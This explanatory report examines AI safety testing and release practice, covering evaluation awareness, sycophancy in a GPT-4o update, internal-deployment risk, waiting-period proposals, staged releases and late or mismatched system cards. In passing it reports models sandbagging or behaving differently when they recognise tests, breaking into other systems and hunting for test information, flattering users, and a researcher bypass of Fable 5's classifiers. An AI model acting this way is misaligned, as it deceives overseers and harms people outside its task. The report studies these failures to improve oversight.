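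A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may behave the same even if it does. Anthropic tries to measure whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. An investigator examines signs of the model's internal activity during a test conversation, and another model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

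That doesn't mean 43% of the results were wrong. cheema argues that the wording of Anthropic's system card makes it unclear even how common awareness was, and that the card includes little or nothing on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

Testers can work out the worst case. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. If it recognised 43% of 10,000 tests without a failure, 5,700 would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%. If it recognised 99%, only 100 would count and the bound would be 3%, or up to three million failures in 100 million conversations. A large set of tests therefore remains useful if the model recognises a moderate share of them, but could become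 almost worthless if it recognises nearly all.

Awareness may also be more common than measured, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges in its assessment. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic is also concerned that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities. It might do so because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release.

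A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models became so focused on solving a cybersecurity test that they went looking for information about it. Developers can make tests more realistic, and Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. But Business Standard also reports that Anthropic admits its ways of measuring whether models know they are being tested are imperfect, so the company can't be sure how well the more realistic tests work.

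### Anthropic's advice on building tests

On 13 November 2026, the day after cheema's post, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Much of the advice concerns conversations longer than one question and answer. People often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", according to a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In one of Anthropic's examples, reported by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam.

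Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and react to each reply, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives even one inappropriate reply. This is much stricter than grading each reply separately. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 18% of 20-reply conversations would fail.

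Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and 86% of the time in tests of longer conversations. The tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would have overestimated how well the model handled longer conversations.

Even long tests can miss harm that develops without anyone intending it. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that tests with several exchanges often assume a malicious user. Someone who gradually comes to rely too heavily on a chatbot over several months isn't attacking it, and each reply may look fine on its own. Long tests also take more time to build and run, which is a problem for outside evaluators who get only a few days with a model.

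Anthropic also warns against judging a model by how often it refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide could score perfectly on a refusal test while giving a person in crisis no support. Testers should count both the harmful requests a model helps with and the harmless ones it rejects. In biology and cybersecurity, a good reply often helps with the legitimate part of a request and leaves out the details that would enable harm.

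That kind of reply is harder to grade than a refusal, and companies increasingly use other models to do the grading. Business Standard describes an AI grader that marks a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also gives the dangerous information. Anthropic wants developers to check such graders against human experts. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result is twice what the 3/n formula gives.

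The other, more routine recommendations are that developers should decide what they are measuring before they start, use fresh questions that the model can't have seen in training, record their settings so that others can repeat the test, and report the statistical uncertainty. Test conditions should also match the product. In guidance on designing such tests, Anthropic advises against measuring a consumer chatbot's risks through the bare programming interface. It also cautions that simulated users are imperfect and recommends checking them against real usage.

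But realistic tests can be dangerous to run. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access after its own incidents. That was probably the responsible choice, but it leaves the company with less evidence about how its models behave online, where customers will use them.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

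OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

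OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. Results from automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's specialists also talked to the model to get a general impression of it, and the company gave the update to a small number of users, who appeared to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

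Some of the specialists noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions, even though the metrics were good. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days.

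By OpenAI's account, its specialists noticed a warning sign before launch, and a test for sycophancy might have confirmed it. The case is therefore weak evidence that some faults can be found only in real use, though it is often used as an example of one. The small trial was also real use, but it gave a misleading result because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and flattering replies can do well on that measure. A company can miss a fault even in real use if it measures the wrong thing.

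Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to its specialists' impressions. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had started praising everything they wrote therefore had no announcement that might have explained why.

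### Which risks can wait for monitoring

Monitoring after release means watching real use for failures and misuse. Some people argue that it matters more than testing beforehand, because tests predict so little. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often can't accurately predict how AI systems will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, said it was very difficult to learn much from results about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because each addition brings more sources of variation.

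Real use also involves far more conversations than testing does. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably be missed in a million tests, but should turn up about ten times in 100 million conversations. Models' behaviour also changes during use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a forecast that was accurate in the first week could be wrong a month later.

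Monitoring finds a harm only after it has begun. OpenAI could stop GPT-4o from flattering people by restoring the old version, but it couldn't undo any rash decision that someone had already made on the model's advice. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, restoring an older version doesn't take the instructions back. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't even withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it.

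The failure rate in ordinary conversations is also the wrong measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. An attacker chooses the questions and keeps trying until one works, so a method that fails for a million ordinary users may still work for the attacker. Capability evaluations are more useful for judging this risk, because a single success shows that the model can do a dangerous task. GPT-5.5's success in the UK institute's simulated network attack is an example.

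Monitoring therefore suits faults that are fairly common, do limited damage each time and are easy to see, such as flattery, invented facts or needless refusals. A developer should still test for these, but it can reasonably accept some uncertainty at launch if it is ready to fix what it finds. It needs to have testing and safeguards in place before release for the risk that people will use a model to develop weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, because a single success could be catastrophic. The same applies to the risk that a model with access to important systems will ignore its limits.

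Some risks need serious effort both before and after release. A bad reply to a suicidal user can contribute to a death, but it may come late in the kind of long conversation that testers struggle to imitate. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, the damage is permanent, even if the developer fixes the fault the next day.

People who doubt that tests predict behaviour have good evidence, including OpenAI's 21-fold error. Their doubts are a good reason to spend more on monitoring for everyday faults. But monitoring would detect irreversible harm only after it had happened, so for those harms the same doubts are a reason to hold a model back for longer or release it with stronger protections.

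## Internal use, limited previews and gradual release

Most of Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by late February 2026, according to a METR chart that Brinton discusses in *If it's not safe for the public*. Anthropic released a model from the Mythos line to the public on 9 June, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. A test that finished in May would have come before the public launch but after about three months of use inside the company. Anyone who hears that a developer tested a model "before release" should therefore ask who could already use it when the test was done.

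### Who can use the model at each stage

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the developer can still change | What testers can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and outsiders if the model escapes or someone steals it | The model, its safeguards and who may use it | Its dangerous abilities and its conduct, before any customer relies on it |
| Selected partners | The partners and anyone their use affects | The same, and it can call each partner | How the model copes with real work by known users |
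| Labelled preview | Anyone who can sign up, and anyone they affect | The model and its safeguards, but not answers already given | Which everyday faults are common |
| General availability | All customers, and users of products built on the model | The same, though withdrawal now breaks those products | Rare faults and new kinds of misuse |
| Open weights | Everyone, for as long as copies exist | Only later versions | Almost anything, but the findings can't change existing copies |

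Developers often skip stages, and one model can be at two stages at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on the same day. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a few partners, with fewer safeguards. A safeguard test of Fable 5 is therefore little help in judging Mythos 5.

Partners who use a model for their own work are outside users, even if the developer calls them testers, so the model counts as released from the day they get access.

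### The danger before anyone outside has access

In January 2025, METR argued that many developers' safety policies, and past work by outside evaluators, including METR, relied too heavily on testing before public release. Testing before sale works well for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. METR worried about theft of the model, misuse by staff, and the possibility that a model with aims of its own could sabotage research, copy itself off the company's machines, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Tests that start after staff have begun using the model are too late to prevent these harms.

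METR still supported tests before public release. But it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It also wanted them to tell the public about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers better. It pointed out that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before they have a product.

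In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during testing, while safeguards used on public versions were off (Gioino, *We can't trust them completely*, 2026). In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the danger to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

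Developers also use their models to write code for later models. A model could falsify experimental results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and the damage might carry over into its successors. Testing a successor just before launch might not reveal where the fault came from.

Both companies now accept part of METR's argument. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and requires a safety review before staff can use a model for practical work. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

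Cancelling a launch doesn't necessarily end a model's use inside the company either. OpenAI hoped to give the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra more training and build later GPT-6 models from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The extra training may remove the faults that stopped the launch, but OpenAI would have to test for them again.

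### A fixed wait before internal use

If internal use is risky, a developer could have to wait before starting it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) sets out a version of this idea.

The developer would save checkpoints throughout training. For each one it wants staff to use, it would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. This would start a waiting period, during which staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Lawmakers would set the length of the wait, perhaps ten days at first and up to 90 later.

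Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, files a checkpoint on 1 March under a ten-day rule. Its staff can start using it on 11 March. If Harrow finishes an improved version on 8 March, staff have to wait until 18 March to use that version, because the new weights have a new fingerprint. Harrow can keep training throughout, since the proposal doesn't count training as internal use.

annawang considered making the wait block further training too, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. New research ideas would also pile up during the delay, so the next model could be a bigger jump.

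The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident. For example, a newly trained model might be able to counter a harmful one that was already causing damage. Lawmakers or a standards body would then confirm or cancel the permission.

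On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would try a narrower wait and proposed a law requiring a longer one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the terms of both. The table also includes a version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wants the wait to count only time when the public can use the model.

| Proposal | Length | When the clock starts | What the developer can't do meanwhile |
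|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When it files the fingerprint | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | When training ends | Use the model for research meant to make its successors more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | About 60–90 days, which a regulator could extend | When training ends | Use the model to make its successors more capable |
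| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | When the public gets the model | Use the model to build its successor |

Anthropic's 14 days include ten weekdays, half the 20 business days that the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests. Ten weekdays is long enough to run existing tests, but often too short to build a new one. Sixty days would include more than 40 weekdays. annawang expects the wait to grow, because some faults appear only during long tasks, when a model has memory, or when many agents work together.

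A longer wait wouldn't guarantee better testing. The fingerprint shows which weights the developer filed and when, but a developer could file it and then do little testing before the wait ended. A law could address this by also requiring a safety review at the end of the wait.

The rules also leave the developer to make some difficult judgements. The developer would at first decide whether a model was capable enough for the wait to apply. annawang would penalise a developer whose decision turned out to be wrong, but has not yet settled on the penalty. Under Anthropic's trial, staff can use a new model for safety and security research as soon as the company has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, but it could also make the model more useful for building its successor.

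Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about a separate delay at Anthropic, which moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and the company alone decides when it is ready to begin. An auditor with a record of fingerprints and access to the company's systems could at least compare the weights in use with those on file, but could still miss a model that the company had never filed.

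Some critics think the wait would achieve too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate depends on one forecast of how fast AI will improve. Even if it is right, a wait that barely slows the industry could still give testers the weeks they need.

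Patel objects that companies could keep their best models from the public while using them to build better ones. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use in developing its successor. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

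They are right that delaying only the public launch doesn't reduce the risks inside the company. But staff don't pose the same danger as the public, because a company can vet a few hundred researchers and watch their work closely, while a public model has to withstand anyone who wants to attack it. Patel partly allows for this, because the public version could have stronger safeguards, as Fable 5 does. His rule would still give a company a reason to hurry its public launch, since its researchers couldn't use the new model to build the next one until 90 days after that launch.

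### From chosen partners to an open preview

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from METR. It argues that companies should keep developing models as fast as they like and face stricter checks only before they make one broadly available. It compares them to drug companies, which develop dangerous compounds in laboratories but have to test a medicine before pharmacies can sell it. The comparison supports careful testing before release but is less helpful on internal use, because an AI model, unlike a compound in a laboratory, could break into another company's computers.

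A gradual release is a compromise between keeping a model inside the company and giving it to everyone. Developers used several kinds in 2026.

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, it limited access to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published that day, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

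By 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began giving the model to a limited number of organisations, and said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September, so even the first customers could read the test results.

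Testing can finish without showing whether a model is safe. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the host Luisa Rodriguez says testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half its tests as tests. If so, access to Astra widened while its safety was still unknown.

Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, as 9to5Google and Business Today reported. A customer who gets Argon later should ask Google which tests it finished before giving the first group access and which it added before widening access.

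Sometimes a government sets the limits. In June 2026, OpenAI appeared to be restricting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the US government's request, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The former White House staffer who wrote it complained that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a wider release. Without a stated requirement, a developer can't finish the tests that would end the restriction.

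With limited access, the developer knows who is using the model, can ask them what went wrong, and can halt the rollout before a fault affects millions of people. Partners also use the model for real work, which testers find hard to imitate.

A small group of partners may never encounter a rare fault. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. If 50 partners hold 6,000 conversations each, the chance that any of them will see one is only about 26%. An open preview with 10 million conversations would produce about ten such answers. The developer would be much more likely to find the fault, but users would already have received dangerous answers.

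Partners also differ from ordinary users. Security specialists' use of a model to look for software flaws won't show how it responds to a lonely teenager. A developer that wants evidence about ordinary users has to give some of them access. It should start with a small number and set a date to review the results before admitting more.

Labels such as "preview" and "experimental" can make a launch sound more limited than it is. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when people outside the company could already use it. Such a label warns users that the model may change or make mistakes, and a business may sensibly keep a preview away from important work. But it doesn't protect someone who loses money to a fraudster using the model, because the victim never saw the label or agreed to take part in a trial.

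A preview is a limited trial only if the developer restricts who can join or how many people can join. If anyone can sign up, attackers can too, so the model needs the same tests for weapons and cyberattack risks as it would before a general release.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the country. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

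Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks.

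According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued its order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The Amazon researchers had in effect run another safeguard test and found a weakness, but neither post by Anthropic suggests that the company had launched the model before finishing its required tests. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks. It was unclear whether this weakness was serious enough to justify taking the model away from everyone.

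Anthropic argues that it wasn't. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block dangerous cyber requests. The company sets them to block many harmless requests too, so an attacker who gets slightly past them will usually reach only something harmless. By its account, the Amazon method unblocked requests within this safety margin, which allowed only routine defensive work. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

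If those comparisons are right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's reasons may have gone beyond the Amazon report. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's agreement is better evidence than Anthropic's opinion alone, but the public is hearing about it from Anthropic.

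During the suspension, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it now notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests by mistake more often.

Anthropic could have added a new classifier without taking the model offline, since both run on its own servers. The suspension kept anyone from using the bypass while the company built the fix. For a more serious weakness, such as one that gave attackers a wide range of new abilities, that pause could be worth the disruption.

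The suspension couldn't recall anything Fable 5 had written in its first three days, and the model's weights still existed. As METR pointed out in 2025, taking a model offline stops outsiders from misusing it through the developer's service, but thieves can still steal the weights unless the company protects them. Customers who had moved their work to Fable 5 in those three days had to find another model without notice.

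Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such bypasses. Their draft covers how much new ability a bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The scale won't settle every dispute, but it would give companies and governments the same criteria for discussing a bypass. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could raise objections before a broad release.

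### Open weights can't come back

None of these repairs would have worked if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights. Anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the model on their own computers after 12 June. They could also have left out the new classifier, because it is a separate system that Anthropic runs alongside the model.

A developer that publishes weights can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. Careful users will probably update, while someone who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old copy and may train it further to remove its refusals. The developer also can't see how people use the model on their own machines, so it has little chance of noticing misuse or warning a victim.

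Open weights let outside researchers test a model for as long as they like, study its internal workings and publish what they find without asking the developer for access. Users also gain some security, because neither a company nor a government can switch off their copy. Fable 5's customers lost access overnight. For a model with modest abilities, these benefits can easily outweigh the loss of control over it.

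If a model might help someone build a weapon, the developer has to assume that the model's safeguards will fail and judge it without them. The developer should test a version with the refusals removed and give testers acting as attackers time to retrain it, because some users will do both. It can also offer the model through its own servers for several months first, and publish the weights only if no serious problem, such as a dangerous ability, turns up.

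## Releases whose safety results came late, covered another version or never appeared

A developer that releases a model gradually can call any of several dates the launch. If the launch is the day outsiders first got access, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all launched well-known models before the public could read the safety results. The companies give different explanations, and the evidence on whether they had finished testing also differs.

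### Testing that ran past the launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It wrote in the model's system card, as quoted by miclchen, that outside testers had access to "various snapshots of the model" from early March to late June. Outside testing therefore began about ten weeks before the launch and continued after it. OpenAI can't have finished the card before late June, when customers had been using the model for about six weeks.

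Outside testing continued after this launch, but that doesn't prove OpenAI had left required tests unfinished. The snapshots came from different stages of training, so the testers may have spent May and June on versions or features that customers didn't have yet. Continuing to test a model already on sale can also be good practice. A reader would need to know which tests OpenAI had to complete by 13 May, and whether it completed them, to tell extra testing from overdue testing.

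OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch on 9 July 2026 because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. If those partners were using the model for their own work, it had in effect been released while the government was still assessing it. However, those assessments may not have been among the tests that OpenAI's own framework required.

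### Reports that followed weeks later

In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, and published its system card weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn noted in their article about Google. Readers can't tell from the delay alone whether the company was still testing or was just slow to write up finished tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the tests before release included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google published a six-page model card two weeks later. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

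Bankston offered two possible explanations for the delay and for what the card left out, such as the results of attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Google may have released the model before finishing its safety testing and still not have finished when the card appeared, or it may have finished but had a new policy of withholding the results until all its users could get the model.

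Google's statement is some evidence against unfinished testing, but the spokesperson said only that evaluations had taken place before release, not that they included every test Google's framework required. The policy explanation fits better with Google's statements that it would put off its technical report until general availability and publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston inferred unfinished testing only from the delay and the gaps in the card. It is therefore more likely that Google finished testing before release and reported it later, but outsiders have to take Google's word that the testing was finished by then.

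A policy of waiting would still leave users without information when they need it. Anyone using the preview in its first three weeks had no safety results to read, and by mid-April Google was also offering the model widely to US college students. Bankston also worried about publishing only one report per model family, because developers fine-tune models for particular work, such as coding or cybersecurity, and a fine-tuned version can behave very differently from the original. If Google reported only on the original, customers using the cybersecurity version might never see results for it.

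Critics accused Google of breaking promises made to the US government and at international summits. Google called the accusation "inaccurate". When Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, the company did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

### Models that launched with no report

In April 2025, while Google was facing this criticism, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a report on o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

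This argument has some merit. If o3 were better than GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task, and OpenAI had judged o3 safe enough to release, GPT-4.1's abilities would add little risk. But a model that scores lower on many benchmarks may still score higher on others. It may also refuse harmful requests less reliably, which tests of o3 wouldn't reveal.

OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, but not enough to make the model unsafe to release by the company's standards. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders couldn't know whether the more capable GPT-4.1 still met those standards. OpenAI's explanation for not publishing a report didn't show which tests it had run, so at launch there was no public evidence of whether it had finished testing.

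xAI did not explain the missing report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks's statement makes it unlikely that xAI had skipped testing altogether, but it doesn't answer Marks's questions.

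Faults appeared soon after Grok 4 launched. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and could answer "MechaHitler", a name from a viral meme about Grok. When they asked what it thought about a subject, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said and tried to agree. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

Users could trigger these faults with short, ordinary questions, so xAI had either tested everyday behaviour too little to notice them or noticed them and launched anyway. The faults are weak evidence about xAI's tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

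xAI did eventually publish a card for Grok 4, as handyai, in *Model Drop*, mentioned when reviewing a later Grok model. The later card makes Grok 4 a case of late publication. To count as finished before release, it would also need evidence of when xAI ran the tests and on which version.

### A report on an earlier version of o1

A safety report can appear promptly but cover the wrong model. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, with a system card in December 2024. Readers noticed that o1 had unexpectedly scored worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks.

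An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version of o1. Its tests for dangerous capabilities had used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way" and wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better. The exchange appears in thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

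Roon meant to reassure people that they were getting a good product, but the explanation is worrying for safety. A checkpoint that follows instructions badly may fail a dangerous task that the release version could complete, which would make the released model look safer than it is. Roon also said that these tests were intended to certify that models aren't dangerous, rather than to show off what they can do. That makes it more important to test the right version, because underestimating what a model can do could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

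Even testers with the right version can underestimate a model. METR found that o1 did about as well on METR's tasks as people given two hours for each. But it estimated that around 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly, so fixing those problems could raise the score considerably. thezvi assumed that METR had tested the final o1 but couldn't confirm it.

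Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the card rated o1 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. thezvi thought that some of the low ratings might really be medium, but would have been surprised to see a high one. thezvi was more concerned that OpenAI might repeat these mistakes with a more dangerous model and rate it medium when it deserved a high rating.

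thezvi sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December 2024, asked which results described the released model, and had received no substantive reply two days later. The title of the post goes further than the evidence in it. Roon's comments establish the mismatch for the dangerous-capability tests and a machine-learning benchmark, but not for every result in the card.

The card came out on time, but because of the mismatch it did not show that OpenAI had finished testing o1 before release. If OpenAI didn't repeat the required tests on the release version, testing was unfinished by this report's definition. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the earlier results still applied, but readers needed to know that it was relying on that judgement.

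Some developers don't say which version of a model they tested. In its November 2025 index of dangerous-capability tests, the Future of Life Institute recorded one statement that the final rounds of testing had used the released version, but marked several other entries "Not Mentioned".

### One card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro

thezvi had also asked about o1 pro, a stronger product that OpenAI launched alongside o1. The same question came up again in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro. Parv Mahajan and a co-author had noticed the gap in OpenAI's reports by accident, after spending $6,000 on a biology benchmark with the older GPT-5.2 Pro when they meant to use the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro scored much better than they expected. They looked for an official safety result to compare it with and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card.

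GPT-5.4 Pro had none either, although OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) the same day. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work that matter to safety, including biological research. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Pro scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mahajan and the co-author said they would bet "significant money" that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking before release.

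Readers on the forum objected that Pro probably wasn't a separate model. One quoted OpenAI's explanation that o3-pro, an earlier Pro product, used the same underlying model as o3, so the o3 card covered its safety. OpenAI had likewise described the Pro version in the GPT-5 card as GPT-5 Thinking with "parallel test time compute", which roughly means that the system works on a problem several times at once and then picks or combines the best answers.

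Mahajan and the co-author accepted the correction and added it to the top of their post. They wrote that Pro was "probably just fancy scaffolding", meaning extra software around the Thinking model. They also acknowledged that cards had been missing since at least o3-pro and that others had noticed before them. But they still recommended that a small independent team test new models that launch without a substantial card, because the extra software can make the whole system more capable.

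Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts. A system that makes eight independent attempts and can always recognise a correct answer will solve it 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). Real systems will do less well, because the attempts tend to share mistakes and the system may pick the wrong answer, but a test that allows one attempt could still badly underestimate what a Pro customer can do.

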